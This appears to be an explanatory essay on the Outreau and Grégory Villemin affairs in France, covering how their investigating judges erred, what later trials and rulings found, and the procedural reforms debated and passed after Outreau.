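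### A new judge and a copied order

Burgaud left for a post in Paris in the summer of 2002, and Cyril Lacombe took over the case on 3 September. The next day Lacombe refused a long list of requests from the bailiff's lawyer, although as a newcomer with no stake in the earlier decisions he might have looked at the file afresh.

The lawyer had asked for an album of photographs of everyone the accusers had named, so that investigators could show it to the children. He wanted the judge to question the French detective whose doubts appeared in the Belgian report. He also wanted his client's work diaries, to prove that the bailiff had dealt with Badaoui's debts in 1995 and 1996, not in 1998 as she claimed. Lacombe answered that the diaries had probably been destroyed, so there was no need to search for them. The same day he refused another suspect separate confrontations with the three accusers,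 saying that Burgaud had already ruled on the matter and nothing had changed. The inquiry doubted that anyone could have mastered the file by then, even if he had started reading in late August.

Lacombe signed the 93-page committal order on 13 March 2003. It reproduced the prosecutor's final submissions of 6 March almost word for word, including the mistake of "nomination" for "domination". Both documents accused a man of raping several children, including his son, between September 1998 and May 2000, although his son was not born until August 2000. The investigating chamber removed that charge before the trial.

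Lacombe denied that this was copying and pasting. He said he had adopted the prosecutor's analysis in full wherever he shared it. The judge who presided over the appeal trial estimated that 95 per cent of committal orders were made this way. Lacombe had also had longer than a week, since the prosecutor had sent a nearly identical version in December. He departed from the prosecutor on one substantial point. Lesigne wanted to drop all the sexual charges against the bailiff's wife, but Lacombe sent her for trial on them. The first court acquitted her.

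Copying also passed on distortions. A social worker had mentioned local gossip that the bailiff had shaved off his beard. His barber told police that the old beard had rounded his face but that anyone who knew him would have recognised him easily. Lesigne's submissions presented the shave as an attempt by the bailiff to alter his appearance, which had "substantially" changed the outline of his face. Lacombe's order repeated the passage.

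Guy Canivet, then the head of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, told the inquiry that nobody was ultimately responsible for detention decisions. The prosecutor asks for detention, the investigating judge requests it, the detention judge orders it and the investigating chamber reviews it, and each relies on the others. He called this "judicial bureaucracy".

Suppose each of four reviewers has a one-in-three chance of noticing a mistake. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 20 per cent of the time (two-thirds to the fourth power). If the last three adopt the first one's view, the chance of missing it is 67 per cent, the same as for one reviewer. The file carries four signatures in both cases, so it looks equally well checked.

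A law professor told the inquiry that reviewing judges in Italy, Britain and Germany, like those in France, approve most of what police and prosecutors ask for, partly because they trust colleagues who know the case better.

### The press

The newspapers paid little attention to the case until November 2001, when police arrested six more people, among them the bailiff, his wife and the priest, and reporters called them "notables". In January 2002 a regional television station made public a letter in which Legrand told his invented story of the murdered girl. National papers then described a Franco-Belgian paedophile ring, often as plain fact. Several wrongly identified Legrand's father, a metalworker, as the owner of a sex shop in Ostend. In April 2002 a France 3 programme established that the father did not appear in Ostend's register of businesses, but few other outlets reported this.

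The coverage affected the evidence. In December 2001 one of the brothers told Burgaud about abuse at a farm in Belgium "that we saw in the newspaper and on TV". A girl from another family named one of her attackers as Legrand because she had heard the name on television.

The media attention also gave judges a reason to keep people in prison. In several orders, judges cited the disturbance to public order and said that the attention had made it worse. Rubantel remembered thirty or forty people shouting "Death to the paedophiles" as police led suspects away. The pressure was real in early 2002, but a request to extend Dausque's detention still cited the coverage in February 2003, when there was hardly any. Journalists told the inquiry that nobody had protested when judges released Grenon, who admitted her guilt. A court reporter from *Le Figaro* asked why the judges had not tried releasing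 the others, "just to see".

### Saint-Omer and Paris

The trial of all seventeen defendants opened at Saint-Omer on 4 May 2004. Badaoui broke down in tears and admitted that she had lied to incriminate most of them (Taipei Times, 2005). Her husband, Thierry Delay, who had denied everything for three years, confessed and cleared the others. Before the end of the month, the court had released the eight defendants who were still in prison and would later be acquitted.

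A study of the inquiry's hearings, *Présentation : Le phénomène Outreau*, distinguishes the transcribed speech of the investigation from speech in court, where others can contradict it. Florence Aubenas, who covered the trial for *Libération*, saw the difference. At first about half of the reporters believed in the ring. Then they saw the accused avoid touching each other on the benches, because each thought he was the only innocent person there. The accused had supposedly run a business together, but they behaved like strangers. One after another they stood up and protested their innocence in tears. This was weaker evidence than the retraction, since guilty people can also cry, but no reviewing judge had ever seen all the accused in one room.

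On 2 July the court acquitted seven defendants. It convicted the four guilty adults and six others who were innocent, and sent two of the six back to prison for three weeks. French assize courts did not then give written reasons for their verdicts, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Badaoui's retraction may have carried less weight than it seems to in hindsight, because she was unreliable both when she accused people and when she retracted. French Fresh News (2015) mentions her reversals during the investigation and at both trials, and the jurors had to decide which version to believe.

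They also lacked some of the best evidence for the defence. Masson's final police report had concluded that the searches confirmed neither the Belgian theory nor a structured network, and that the truth was probably "much simpler and much more sordid". The prosecution did not call him. Lesigne said that he had instructions to prefer officers who had worked on the ground, and that the defence could have called Masson itself. But during the trial the chief prosecutor at Douai had written to the justice minister that the reason for not calling him was the report's "particularly cautious and subjective" conclusions.

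The invented murder was also missing from the trial file. Badaoui had confirmed it after Burgaud read Legrand's letter to her, and her confirmation was the clearest evidence that she would agree to a false story. But in April 2002 Burgaud had moved the murder allegation into a separate file, which the defence could not see. When lawyers raised it at Saint-Omer, they were told that the matter was still under investigation. Lesigne, who had shared Burgaud's theory since 2001, argued it to the jury himself as prosecutor. His superior thought this right, because a prosecutor should answer in court for what he has written. Yves Jannier, who prosecuted at the appeal, thought someone else should argue the case.

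The six could appeal only because the law of June 2000 that created the detention judge had also introduced appeals against assize verdicts. Before then, they could have challenged their convictions only on points of law. The second trial took place in Paris in November 2005, and this time the presiding judge called Masson to testify. A foster carer testified that the girl in her care had never heard anything about the case on radio or television. The carer's own earlier reports contradicted this, and she admitted that the girl had seen a magazine with a photograph of two of the accused, captioned "The paedophiles of Outreau". Dausque's lawyer said that he had to wait for this trial before anyone listened to him.

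The appeal court acquitted all six. It had a great advantage over the first court because everyone in the room knew how the case had fallen apart at Saint-Omer. The two trials are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that an open hearing reliably corrects a flawed case file. The first hearing discredited the main accuser, yet the court still convicted six of the thirteen innocent people.

### Rennes and the continuing dispute

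In 2015 an assize court in Rennes tried Legrand again, for acts he had allegedly committed before he turned eighteen and that the earlier trials had not covered. Two of the brothers, by then adults, maintained that he had been one of their attackers. According to French Fresh News, Delay testified that only four adults had been involved. Delay is hardly a trustworthy witness, but he was already serving twenty years and had no obvious reason to protect Legrand. The court acquitted Legrand.

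The argument continued after the verdict. Le Quotidien du Médecin wrote that the verdict had again cast doubt on what child victims say, and quoted a senior justice ministry official who feared a swing from treating a child's word almost as gospel to assuming that the child is lying. The brothers were real victims but could still be wrong about Legrand, so neither attitude fits them.

Police searched with diggers and a helicopter for the girl who had allegedly been murdered, and nobody had reported such a child missing in Belgium. Legrand told Burgaud on 19 February 2002, six weeks after writing his letter, that he had made the story up. Some people still believe in the ring. *Outreau case resume and explanation 5 mins video*, a post on a personal blog hosted by the news site Mediapart, describes a vast network and criticizes the courts for not following up the murder because no body turned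 up.

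## The Villemin affair: an earlier investigating judge who changed suspects

Sixteen years before the Outreau investigation, another young investigating judge worked alone on a heavily publicized French case. On 16 October 1984 someone killed four-year-old Grégory Villemin. Searchers found his bound body that evening in the Vologne, a river in the Vosges in eastern France. For years an anonymous person, whom the press called the crow (*le corbeau*), had threatened the family by letter and telephone. A new letter claimed the killing as revenge on the boy's father. No court has convicted anyone of the murder.

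The judge, Jean-Michel Lambert, was in his early thirties. At the time, an investigating judge could jail a suspect without a second judge's approval. Lambert later admitted that he had been unprepared for the enormous interest in the case and complained of poor support from the judiciary, according to *Grégory Villemin case* (2017), a news report published just after his death.

### The case against Bernard Laroche

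The gendarmes, the military force that polices rural France, looked for the killer among the family's relatives and became interested in Bernard Laroche, a cousin of the father, and in Laroche's teenage sister-in-law. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°181 du 19 février 2019 (18-83.360)* (2019), a ruling by France's highest criminal court, shows how her account changed.

She first said that the school bus had dropped her off at about 5.20 on the afternoon of the killing, and that she had then gone to an aunt's house, where Laroche was already watching television with his small son on his knees. Laroche said that he had arrived at about 5.30 and found her there, so each claimed to have arrived second. The bus driver said she had not been on the bus. One schoolgirl agreed with him, but another, who was her friend and relative, said the two of them had sat side by side on it.

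On the morning of 2 November the gendarmes questioned her again, as a witness. She admitted she had lied when describing the driver, then said that Laroche had picked her up from school by car. He had stopped in Lépanges, where the Villemins lived, and come back with a little boy she did not know. In another village he had got out with the boy and returned alone. After a forty-minute break, the gendarmes asked only whether the boy matched the picture in the newspapers the day after the drive. She said he did. They then placed her in custody. She had no lawyer, nobody told her she could stay silent, and nobody informed her family. Lambert authorised an extra day of custody.

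The statement was real evidence, because her first account was at least partly false and the new one explained why the driver had not seen her. But for more than two weeks the papers had shown the boy's face, his village and the place where the body was found. She could have told this story because she had been in that car or because she wanted the questions to stop. The final question was an especially weak test, because she was shown only one photograph, a famous one, and had only to say yes.

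Lambert charged Laroche with murder and jailed him. Within days the girl withdrew her statement, and she later accused the gendarmes of tampering with a witness and forging records. A judge in Dijon dismissed that complaint in June 1988, and the court of appeal upheld the dismissal.

The case against Laroche also relied on handwriting reports that linked him to the crow's letters. The court of appeal in Nancy struck out the reports because of procedural errors, without ruling on whether the experts were right. Lambert released Laroche in February 1985.

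On 29 March the boy's father, Jean-Marie Villemin, shot Laroche dead. Villemin was not tried until late 1993, when the presiding judge in Dijon turned the trial into a public inquiry into the whole affair, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. According to The Independent, the prosecutor asked for ten years and the court imposed five, one of them suspended. Laroche never stood trial and remains presumed innocent.

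### The turn to the mother

By the time Laroche died, Lambert had taken the gendarmes off the case and given it to a different police force. In March 1985 new handwriting experts named the boy's mother, Christine Villemin, as the likely author of the anonymous letters. Two women from the village gave statements that cast suspicion on her. In July Lambert charged her with murdering her son and jailed her. She was pregnant and went on hunger strike.

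The accusation chamber in Nancy, the forerunner of today's investigating chamber, freed Christine Villemin after just eleven days because the evidence was thin and nobody had offered a coherent motive. The judges who reviewed the Outreau detentions, by contrast, rarely examined the evidence. The day after Villemin's release, *Libération* printed an essay in which the novelist Marguerite Duras imagined her as the killer.

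But the chamber had only ended her detention, and the charge stood. In December 1986 the same court committed her for trial. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in March 1987 and sent the case to a different court of appeal, in Dijon. It is hard to say whether review worked here, because the Nancy judges saw the weakness of the case when deciding whether to keep a pregnant woman in prison, but seventeen months later thought it strong enough for a jury.

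### What Maurice Simon found

Maurice Simon, the 64-year-old president of the Dijon chamber and a former investigating judge, took over the investigation in June 1987. According to Tourancheau's *Maurice Simon*, he read the file and concluded that he did not know when, how, where, why or by whom the child had been killed. He postponed the mother's trial and started investigating again. Unlike the judge who inherited the Outreau file, he did not treat his predecessor's decisions as settled.

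Simon kept private notebooks, which his son gave to the courts in 2016. French television published extracts in July 2017. Lambert had been found dead that same week. In the extracts, Simon wrote of Lambert's "intellectual disorder", presumably meaning muddled thinking rather than an illness, and called the case against the mother "a miscarriage of justice in all its horror".

A more specific entry, from January 1989 and quoted in the Cour de cassation's ruling, records what the chief prosecutor in Dijon had told Simon about the submissions that closed Lambert's investigation. The local prosecutor's draft had set out what was troubling about the Laroche lead, alongside the evidence against the mother. His superior in Nancy had then ordered him to delete everything about Laroche's possible guilt. This is hearsay, and Simon, who was angry about it, wrote it down more than two years after the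 event. If it is accurate, the judges who committed the mother for trial received submissions from which the main rival theory had been removed.

By September 1988, Simon was writing in his private notebooks that the real culprits were in Laroche's circle and had political protection, a belief no court has upheld. The former teenage witness later argued that the notebooks proved he was biased against her family and that his work should be annulled. The Cour de cassation refused, holding that courts assess only what a judge says and does, not what he thinks. It cited Simon's interview with her in October 1987, when he had asked open or precise questions that explored both guilt and innocence.

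The distinction makes legal sense, since nobody could investigate a murder for three years without forming opinions. It is less convincing psychologically, because confirmation bias can affect which leads a judge follows without showing in any single interview. The hostile entries also date from after the interview, so it is little evidence of how he would have questioned her once he held those views. He summoned her again in January 1989, but she did not come.

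Heart trouble forced Simon to hand over the case in 1990. On 3 February 1993 the Dijon chamber, under his successor, ended more than seven years of proceedings against Christine Villemin with a 93-page ruling that reviewed the evidence for and against her. Chauvin (2026) explains in *Affaire Grégory* that the judges cited an "absence of charges", an exceptional formula in French law that amounts to declaring a person innocent.

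### Persisting and switching

Burgaud, the judge at Outreau, kept to one theory despite growing evidence against it. Lambert gave up his first theory when it lost its support, and he was right to release Laroche given the evidence he had at the time. He hardly showed tunnel vision in the narrow sense of refusing to change his mind, but within nine months he charged two people with the same murder, on theories that could not both be true.

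This can happen without any stubbornness. Suppose five people are each 20 per cent likely to be the killer. A witness statement against the first suspect, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises his probability to 50 per cent. If a retraction cancels the statement completely, his probability returns to 20 per cent. New evidence of equal strength then raises a second suspect's probability to 50 per cent. An investigator who brings charges at that level has now accused two people, at least one of them wrongly, although he weighed each item correctly and changed his mind when he should have.

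The investigating judge's mistake was to commit himself too early. The collapse of one case also does little to support the next. If there were five equally likely suspects, proving the first innocent would raise the probability of guilt for each of the others only from 20 to 25 per cent. A retraction is much weaker evidence than proof of innocence, so the case against Christine Villemin had to rest almost entirely on evidence against her.

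Switching suspects also does harm that a later change of mind can't undo. Once a judge had told Jean-Marie Villemin that Laroche was his son's murderer, releasing Laroche did not take the accusation back. After the shooting, nobody could question Laroche again or try him, so the theory against him could be neither proved nor ruled out. The next suspect then faced investigators who were under even more pressure to get a result.

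The case needed evidence that would differ depending on who was guilty, most obviously the time and place of death. The girl's account put Laroche back at the aunt's house by 5.30, so a reliable finding that the boy died later would have disproved her account. It would also have tested the mother's account of her afternoon. In 1984 an autopsy and a search of the riverbank were ordinary ways to look for the time and place of death. Nearly three years later, Simon could not find either fact in the file.

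Recordings of the crow's calls might also have helped, and the Dijon chamber ordered an expert study of the voices in 2010. Lambert doesn't deserve blame for every gap in the evidence. Nobody took care to preserve DNA on the cords because it couldn't yet be used to identify a person.

Both judges collected evidence about whoever they suspected at the time, and too little that could distinguish one explanation from another. Burgaud needed someone to make him take the contrary evidence seriously. That would have helped Lambert less, since his first theory quickly collapsed anyway. Lambert needed a reason to wait, and someone to insist that he secure the physical evidence before he named anyone. Reporters who wanted a culprit gave him a reason to hurry.

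### The case since 1993

Judges have reopened the investigation several times, mostly because of new laboratory methods. In December 2008 the Dijon court ordered DNA tests on the evidence. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Affaire Grégory* (2009) listed the cord, the boy's clothes, packaging and a syringe found near the body, and reported that almost four months after the order the judges had still not chosen an expert.

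In June 2017 the president of the Dijon investigating chamber placed three people under formal investigation over the boy's abduction and death: the former teenage witness, by then in her late forties, and Grégory's great-aunt and her husband. All three denied any part in it. The chamber annulled the placements in 2018 because its president had made alone a decision that required the whole panel.

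The witness also challenged her 1984 custody. In November 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether French laws respect the constitution, found that the old rules on detaining minors failed to protect their rights. The Cour de cassation therefore overturned the decision that had upheld her custody, and the Paris court of appeal later annulled the custody itself. The statement that led to Laroche's imprisonment came partly from an interrogation that French courts now regard as unlawful.

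Formal proceedings resumed on 24 October 2025, when the great-aunt, now 81, was placed under formal investigation for criminal association after an expert concluded that she wrote the letter claiming the murder. Particle.news' *Dijon Court Orders Interrogation of Grégory Villemin’s Great-Aunt* reports that the investigating chamber had ordered her questioning against the prosecutors' assessment of the evidence. On 15 July 2026 the same chamber ruled that the three-year time limit for prosecuting that offence had run out. Le Quotidien's *Affaire Grégory* (2026) reports that the chief prosecutor had agreed with the defence about the time limit. She maintains her innocence, and her lawyer says that nothing in the file connects her with the killing.

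Handwriting and style experts have now pointed to at least three people: Laroche, the boy's mother and his great-aunt. They did not all study the same letters, and more than one person may have written them. Even so, given this record, any single attribution should get a modest likelihood ratio and is a poor basis for charging someone without independent evidence.

Most corrections in the case have concerned procedure. Courts threw out the first handwriting reports, the charges of 2017, the girl's custody and the charge of 2025 without deciding whether the accusation was true. The main exceptions are the mother's release in 1985 and the ruling of 1993, and even that ruling did not end the accusations against her. In 2026 the mother sued a former journalist who had called her the murderer on Facebook and had written that no confession was needed because "she does nothing but lie". *Affaire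 Grégory* (Martin, 2026) reported that a Paris court convicted the former journalist of defamation on 7 December 2026 and ordered her to pay 4,000 euros.

The murder investigation remains open because the time limit that protected the great-aunt does not apply to abduction and murder. The parents decided not to appeal against the July ruling and to wait for further DNA and style analyses. Some of the DNA from the crime scene has still not been identified. The chief prosecutor in Dijon hopes a new law on genetic genealogy, which traces people through their relatives' DNA, may help identify it, but he has warned that the samples may not be good enough.

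## What France reformed after Outreau, and why the investigating judge survived

On 7 December 2005, six days after a Paris court cleared the last of the Outreau defendants, the Assemblée nationale voted unanimously for an inquiry into the case. André Vallini, an opposition Socialist, chaired the panel of thirty deputies, and Philippe Houillon of the governing party wrote its report. It was the first parliamentary inquiry since the Fifth Republic began in 1958 to examine how the courts had handled a particular case.

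### The inquiry

The deputies heard 221 people between January and April 2006. The Assemblée nationale's *Commissions d'enquête et Missions d'information* (2006) reports that 170 hours of hearings were open to the press and 30 were private. Houillon admitted that he and most of the members were at first wary of letting reporters in, partly because they feared destabilising the courts. About five million people watched Burgaud's testimony on television. He had asked to appear in public and had agreed to let the acquitted defendants sit in the room, but some critics thought the scene resembled a people's jury.

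One magistrates' organisation and several groups of judges disputed the inquiry's right to question them, saying it breached the separation of powers and threatened judicial independence. Houillon replied that the law bars parliamentary inquiries only into matters still before the courts, and that this case was closed. The deputies also reminded judges that they could refuse to discuss their deliberations. The Conseil supérieur de la magistrature, the council that disciplines magistrates, had approved the principle of an inquiry beforehand.

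The objection still has some force, because a judge who expects to defend a ruling on live television may start to rule with the public in mind. In early 2002, a crowd outside the courthouse where Burgaud worked wanted the suspects in prison.

The members adopted the report's 80 proposals unanimously in June 2006, although the Socialists attached alternatives on two points. In his foreword, Vallini presented Outreau as part of a wider problem. He wrote that about 20,000 of the 60,000 people in French prisons were awaiting trial and that courts would probably find 2,000 of them innocent.

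### Whether to abolish the office

The best-known plan to abolish the investigating judge was by then some fifteen years old. A commission on criminal justice and human rights, chaired by the law professor Mireille Delmas-Marty, had argued that nobody should both gather evidence and rule on the suspect's rights. It wanted prosecutors to direct all investigations. A judge who gathered no evidence would rule on detention and disputes between the parties, and the appeal-court chamber could take a case away from a prosecutor who handled it badly. The defence and the victims would gain new powers to request inquiries. Delmas-Marty defended the idea again before the deputies in March 2006.

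Another law professor, Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, told the inquiry that Napoleon's code had barred prosecutors from investigating at all, because a man who could both prosecute and investigate would be, in the words of the statesman Cambacérès, "a little tyrant". Prosecutors and police had since taken over simple cases, then harder ones, until it began to seem odd that a separate official, the investigating judge, still handled the rest.

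Houillon found the Delmas-Marty plan coherent but rejected it. He pointed to the Worms case in Germany, where prosecutors direct investigations and a separate judge rules on detention. In 1997, after three trials, courts there acquitted 25 people accused of raping sixteen children. Some of the defendants had spent nearly two years in detention. The case shows that the German system can fail in the same way as the French one, but not which fails more often. Houillon had no figures on that.

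His better argument was that the detention judge already did roughly what the new supervising judge would do, and had approved nearly every request to jail the innocent Outreau suspects. Supporters of the plan could answer that a full-time judge facing a stronger defence would do better. That would cost money, and the model also depends on the defence finding its own evidence. Gilbert Thiel, an investigating judge, recalled a baggage handler at Roissy airport whose relatives had falsely accused him of terrorism. Thiel doubted that the man would have been cleared so readily if proving his innocence had been up to his lawyers.

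The other difficulty was that prosecutors answer to the justice minister, so giving them every investigation would require making them independent. The minister would then no longer be able to run a single criminal policy for the whole country. Claude Choquet, who led the investigating judges' association, predicted local fiefdoms, each with its own priorities. Houillon also cited Italy, which abandoned its inquisitorial procedure in 1989 and had been amending the replacement almost continuously since.

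### Three judges instead of one

Houillon blamed many of the failures at Outreau on judges working alone. He therefore proposed keeping the judicial investigation but giving it to panels of three judges: an experienced one in charge, a less senior one and one fresh from the school for judges. Youth alone did not seem to be the problem, since one of the two investigating judges in the well-regarded Angers case had been about Burgaud's age. The three would decide together whom to place under formal investigation, whom to detain and when to close a case, but one or two of them could do routine work.

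The panel also proposed replacing the detention judge, but the Socialist members disagreed. They thought it humanly impossible for judges to decide objectively whether to jail someone they had just placed under formal investigation. They wanted to keep the detention judge and make the post full-time, as it already was in Paris.

Jean-Paul Garraud, one of the inquiry's vice-presidents, doubted the value of panels. He said that three judges had the same few days for a file whether it ran to a few pages or fifty volumes, which made the panel a façade. The Outreau case supports his view, because the investigating chamber at Douai was a panel yet upheld nearly all the detentions that the inquiry examined.

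How much a panel helps also depends on what happens when its members disagree. Suppose each of three judges reads the file independently and has a one-in-three chance of noticing that the case is unsound. If a single doubter can convince the others or halt the case, the panel will catch the mistake about 70 per cent of the time. If the majority decides and nobody changes their mind, the panel will catch it only 26 per cent of the time, less often than a judge working alone.

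Under Houillon's plan, a single member of the panel who thought the investigation incomplete could have refused to close it and listed the missing inquiries. The investigating chamber would then have settled the matter. The panel would also have had to circulate a summary of the evidence for and against each suspect before the prosecutor wrote anything. This was meant to end the practice of copying the prosecutor's submissions into the committal order.

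The inquiry recommended a compulsory review of detention every three months, alternating between the panel and the investigating chamber, and a limit of two years before trial in most serious cases. Houillon took the idea of automatic review from Germany, where a court of appeal examines the whole case after six months. Of 34,414 detentions there in 2003, about 80 per cent ended within six months. In France, detention for the most serious offences lasted 24 months on average. But the German figure covers offences of every kind, and German investigations were short (1.9 months on average), so the review may only partly explain the shorter detentions.

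### What happened to Burgaud

On the day of the Paris verdict, the justice minister ordered the judicial inspectorate to look for misconduct by individual magistrates. When the inspectors wanted to interview Burgaud a second time, they refused to let a lawyer accompany him, and he did not attend. (The parliamentary inquiry let him bring lawyers, provided they kept silent.)

The deputy Raoult (2006) wrote in *Question écrite n° 100299* that the inspectors had found no "fault or error" on Burgaud's part. He thought this looked like a profession protecting its own. In July 2006, replying to Remiller's question about what sanctions the judge might face (*Question écrite n° 42896*), the minister announced that he had nevertheless referred both Burgaud and the prosecutor, Lesigne, to the disciplinary council.

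In April 2009 the council gave Burgaud a reprimand, the lightest penalty available. He had mostly used powers that the law gave him, and dozens of colleagues had let his decisions stand. Étienne Blanc, a member of the inquiry, said the hearings had shown that Burgaud followed the code, and that he should not carry the blame alone. Although a reprimand may seem light given the years that innocent people spent in detention, a much heavier penalty would have been hard to justify unless the magistrates who reviewed his work received one too.

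The rules changed while the case was pending. After the council's decision, Hunault asked in *Question écrite n° 48840* what the government would do about magistrates' accountability. The minister's reply listed a new penalty, a ban of up to five years on posts in which a judge decides alone. This penalty fit the inquiry's diagnosis but came too late to apply to anyone involved in Outreau. A 2008 constitutional amendment also let members of the public complain directly to the council.

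### The law of 5 March 2007

The government's bill reached parliament in autumn 2006 under an urgent procedure. In *Question écrite n° 122544*, Chassaigne complained that ministers had drafted it without consulting the magistrates' unions. In the Sénat's *Les conclusions de la commission des lois* (2007), the rapporteur conceded that it addressed only some of the failures at Outreau. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale* (2007), the final text that deputies passed on 22 February, contains the main provisions.

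**Investigation centres and joint assignment.** France had about 180 courts with at least one investigating judge, and 66 of them had only one, according to *La loi du 5 mars 2007 et l'instruction préparatoire* (2007) by Guéry, then the senior investigating judge in Nice. From March 2008, the law of 5 March 2007 reserved serious crimes for courts with an investigation centre (*pôle de l'instruction*), where several judges work side by side. The law also made it easier to assign two or more judges to one case.

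Burgaud had been free to turn down a second judge. Under the new rules the lead judge can still object, but the president of the investigating chamber can overrule the objection, and the defence can ask for this. One judge still directs the case, and only that judge can request detention. The others may co-sign the closing order. If they don't, the defence gains a right to appeal if the order sends the case to trial, so a sceptical colleague can help the defence by not signing.

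Guéry expected some lawyers to request a second judge mainly to hamper the first. He also warned that the tactic could backfire if the second judge agreed with the first, as Burgaud's successor, Cyril Lacombe, had done at Outreau. The centres remain, and they have moved serious cases away from smaller towns. The Ardennes lost all of its serious criminal cases to Reims, as Warsmann complained in *Question écrite n° 36301*.

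**Recorded questioning.** Police must film the questioning of people in custody for serious crimes, and investigating judges must film suspects' interviews and confrontations in such cases. Defence lawyers at Outreau had disputed the accuracy of the written records and whether Burgaud's questions had suggested the answers. Burgaud told the inquiry that recordings would at least show what had happened.

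But judges may order a viewing of the recording only if someone disputes the written record. Recording everyone isn't compulsory when there are too many suspects to film at once, so some could still be questioned off camera after a mass arrest like the one of March 2001. The law at first exempted organised crime and terrorism, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck down that exception in 2012.

**Separate confrontations.** Burgaud and the investigating chamber had refused to replace the group confrontations with separate ones, reasoning that the confrontations had already taken place. A suspect accused by several people may now ask to face each of them separately, and the judge cannot refuse merely because a group session is planned. This right is still in the code. It is most useful early on, because accusers who have already heard one another's stories can repeat them when questioned separately.

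Until 2007 the investigating judge chose experts and wrote their questions in private. Article 161-1 now requires the judge to send the assignment to the prosecutor and the parties' lawyers, who have ten days to ask for different questions or for an additional expert from the official lists. Under this rule, lawyers at Outreau could have objected when Burgaud asked whether a suspect had the traits of "sexual abusers". They could also have proposed a second psychologist, instead of getting one whom the first had recommended.

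The judge may still refuse, and only the president of the investigating chamber can reverse the refusal. The article also doesn't apply in urgent cases. In 2009 Chossy complained in *Question écrite n° 56777* that the inquiry's proposals on experts had come to nothing. The minister answered that the law had taken full account of them. That was too generous, because the inquiry had asked for a *right* to a second opinion, and the parties can still only request one and appeal if the judge refuses.

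**Recording of children.** This law introduced today's strict rule on filming children by removing the need for the child's consent. Lack of consent had been the usual reason for not recording children at Outreau.

Judges may now order pretrial detention only if specific facts in the file show that no milder measure would be enough. Media attention alone can no longer count as a disturbance to public order; judges in the Outreau case had cited it to keep people in prison. A suspect who has no lawyer at the first detention hearing must be offered one, and the hearing is public for adults unless there is a good reason to close it.

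The periodic review is much weaker than the inquiry wanted. After three months of detention, the president of the investigating chamber can choose to call a public hearing on the whole case. The chamber can then release people, order inquiries, add judges or remove the investigating judge. These powers are strong, but nobody can appeal if the president decides against a hearing, and another hearing can be held only six months after the chamber's ruling. At Outreau, the decision to call a hearing would have belonged to Didier Beauvais, who had kept most of the defence's appeals over investigative requests from reaching the full panel.

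Parliament did not adopt the two-year limit on detention either, although the average investigation that leads to an assize court now takes longer than that.

Guéry thought the new rules on closing an investigation might be the law's real revolution. The judge now sends the finished file to the prosecutor and the parties at the same time, and the defence can submit written observations before the judge decides. The closing order must set out the evidence for and against each suspect. Under this rule, Lacombe could not simply have reproduced Lesigne's submissions unless they already contained the defence's case. But the inquiry had wanted the judge to write a summary first, and under the law the judge still works from the prosecutor's text.

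Christiane Besnier's study of the hearings, *Présentation : Le phénomène Outreau*, describes the law as bringing public and spoken argument into the investigation, despite a long inquisitorial tradition. Most of the new rights are rights to request something. They give a good lawyer more options, but a suspect like Thierry Dausque, who faced his accusers without a lawyer, would have had trouble using them.

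### The panels that never sat

Deputies added panels of three judges to the government's bill. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale* (2006) marks the chapter on them as new. Under the final version, three judges would decide together on formal investigation, court supervision, requests for detention and the closing of the case. The detention judge kept the final word on detention, as the Socialists had wanted. The article creating the panels did not include Houillon's procedure for a panel member who disagreed.

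The three-judge panels were due to start on 1 January 2010. Guéry thought legislators were optimistic to set a procedure three years in advance, because French procedural laws usually don't last long. He also thought the plan made sense only if every investigation deserved the attention of three judges, and he doubted that they all did.

In 1985, Justice Minister Robert Badinter had persuaded parliament to create similar panels, but parliament repealed the law two years later, before it took effect, mainly because of the cost. Houillon believed his version would be cheaper because it required fewer panels. He estimated that it needed about 110 more judges, at 6.4 million euros a year, and roughly as many clerks. He remarked that the navy had just spent more than that on sending the old aircraft carrier Clemenceau to India and back.

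Successive governments did not find the judges needed for the panels, and Parliament postponed the start of the scheme to 2011, then to 2014, 2015 and finally 2017. According to the Assemblée nationale, a government bill would have repealed the 2007 rules on panels and brought new ones into force in September 2014, but it never became law.

In May 2016 deputies voted to repeal the 2007 panel scheme. Raimbourg, Le Bouillonnec and Clément (2016) proposed the repeal in *Amendement no 392*, stressing that the scheme covered all investigations. Le Bouillonnec had sat on the Outreau inquiry and voted for its 80 proposals. In July Dolez, Asensi and colleagues (2016) tried to save the panels with *Amendement no 133*, but failed. The repeal became part of *Loi no 2016-1547 du 18 novembre 2016* (Journal officiel, 2016), a broad law on modernising the courts.

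A compulsory panel would have covered Outreau from the first day. Joint assignment already allowed courts to put several judges on a difficult file, but it depends on someone having doubts and asking for help. In the spring of 2001 the case looked terrible but straightforward to many of those involved, because a mother had confessed and her children were naming the other abusers. There were still reasonable arguments for dropping the panels, since courts could already use joint assignment for difficult cases and three judges are a lot for a routine one.

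### The plan to give investigations to prosecutors

While parliament was waiting for the panels, President Nicolas Sarkozy tried to abolish the office. In a speech to the country's senior judges on 7 January 2009, he argued that an investigating judge could not run an inquiry and also protect the suspect's rights. A committee under Philippe Léger, a former advocate general at the European Union's Court of Justice, worked out the details and reported that September. It proposed that prosecutors direct every investigation and that a "judge of inquiry and liberties" authorise searches and telephone taps, rule on detention requests and settle disputes when a prosecutor refused a defence request.

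This was close to the Delmas-Marty model, with one large omission. Most of the committee wanted to leave prosecutors' ties to the executive unchanged. The justice minister appoints and can discipline prosecutors, and at that time could also instruct them to prosecute in a particular case.

Le Quotidien du Médecin wrote that Outreau had made the public demand reform, yet people distrusted the one the government offered, even though it seemed to follow from the affair. The paper accepted that Sarkozy wanted to protect the innocent, but feared that his reform would replace an overbearing judge with an overbearing government. Michèle Alliot-Marie, the justice minister, would say only that a reform of the prosecutors' status would come later. The paper also suspected that a planned change to time limits for prosecution would help people involved in corruption cases.

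The European Court of Human Rights strengthened the objection. *Medvedyev* concerned the crew of a cargo ship that the French navy had seized in the Atlantic on suspicion of drug smuggling. In March 2010 the court's Grand Chamber held that an official who reviews an arrest must be independent of both the executive and the parties. It accepted that French investigating judges could fill this role. *Moulin*, decided that November, concerned a Toulouse lawyer who had spent five days in custody before seeing a judge. A deputy prosecutor had seen her earlier, but the court held that this did not count, because French prosecutors depend on the executive and may later argue the case against the suspect.

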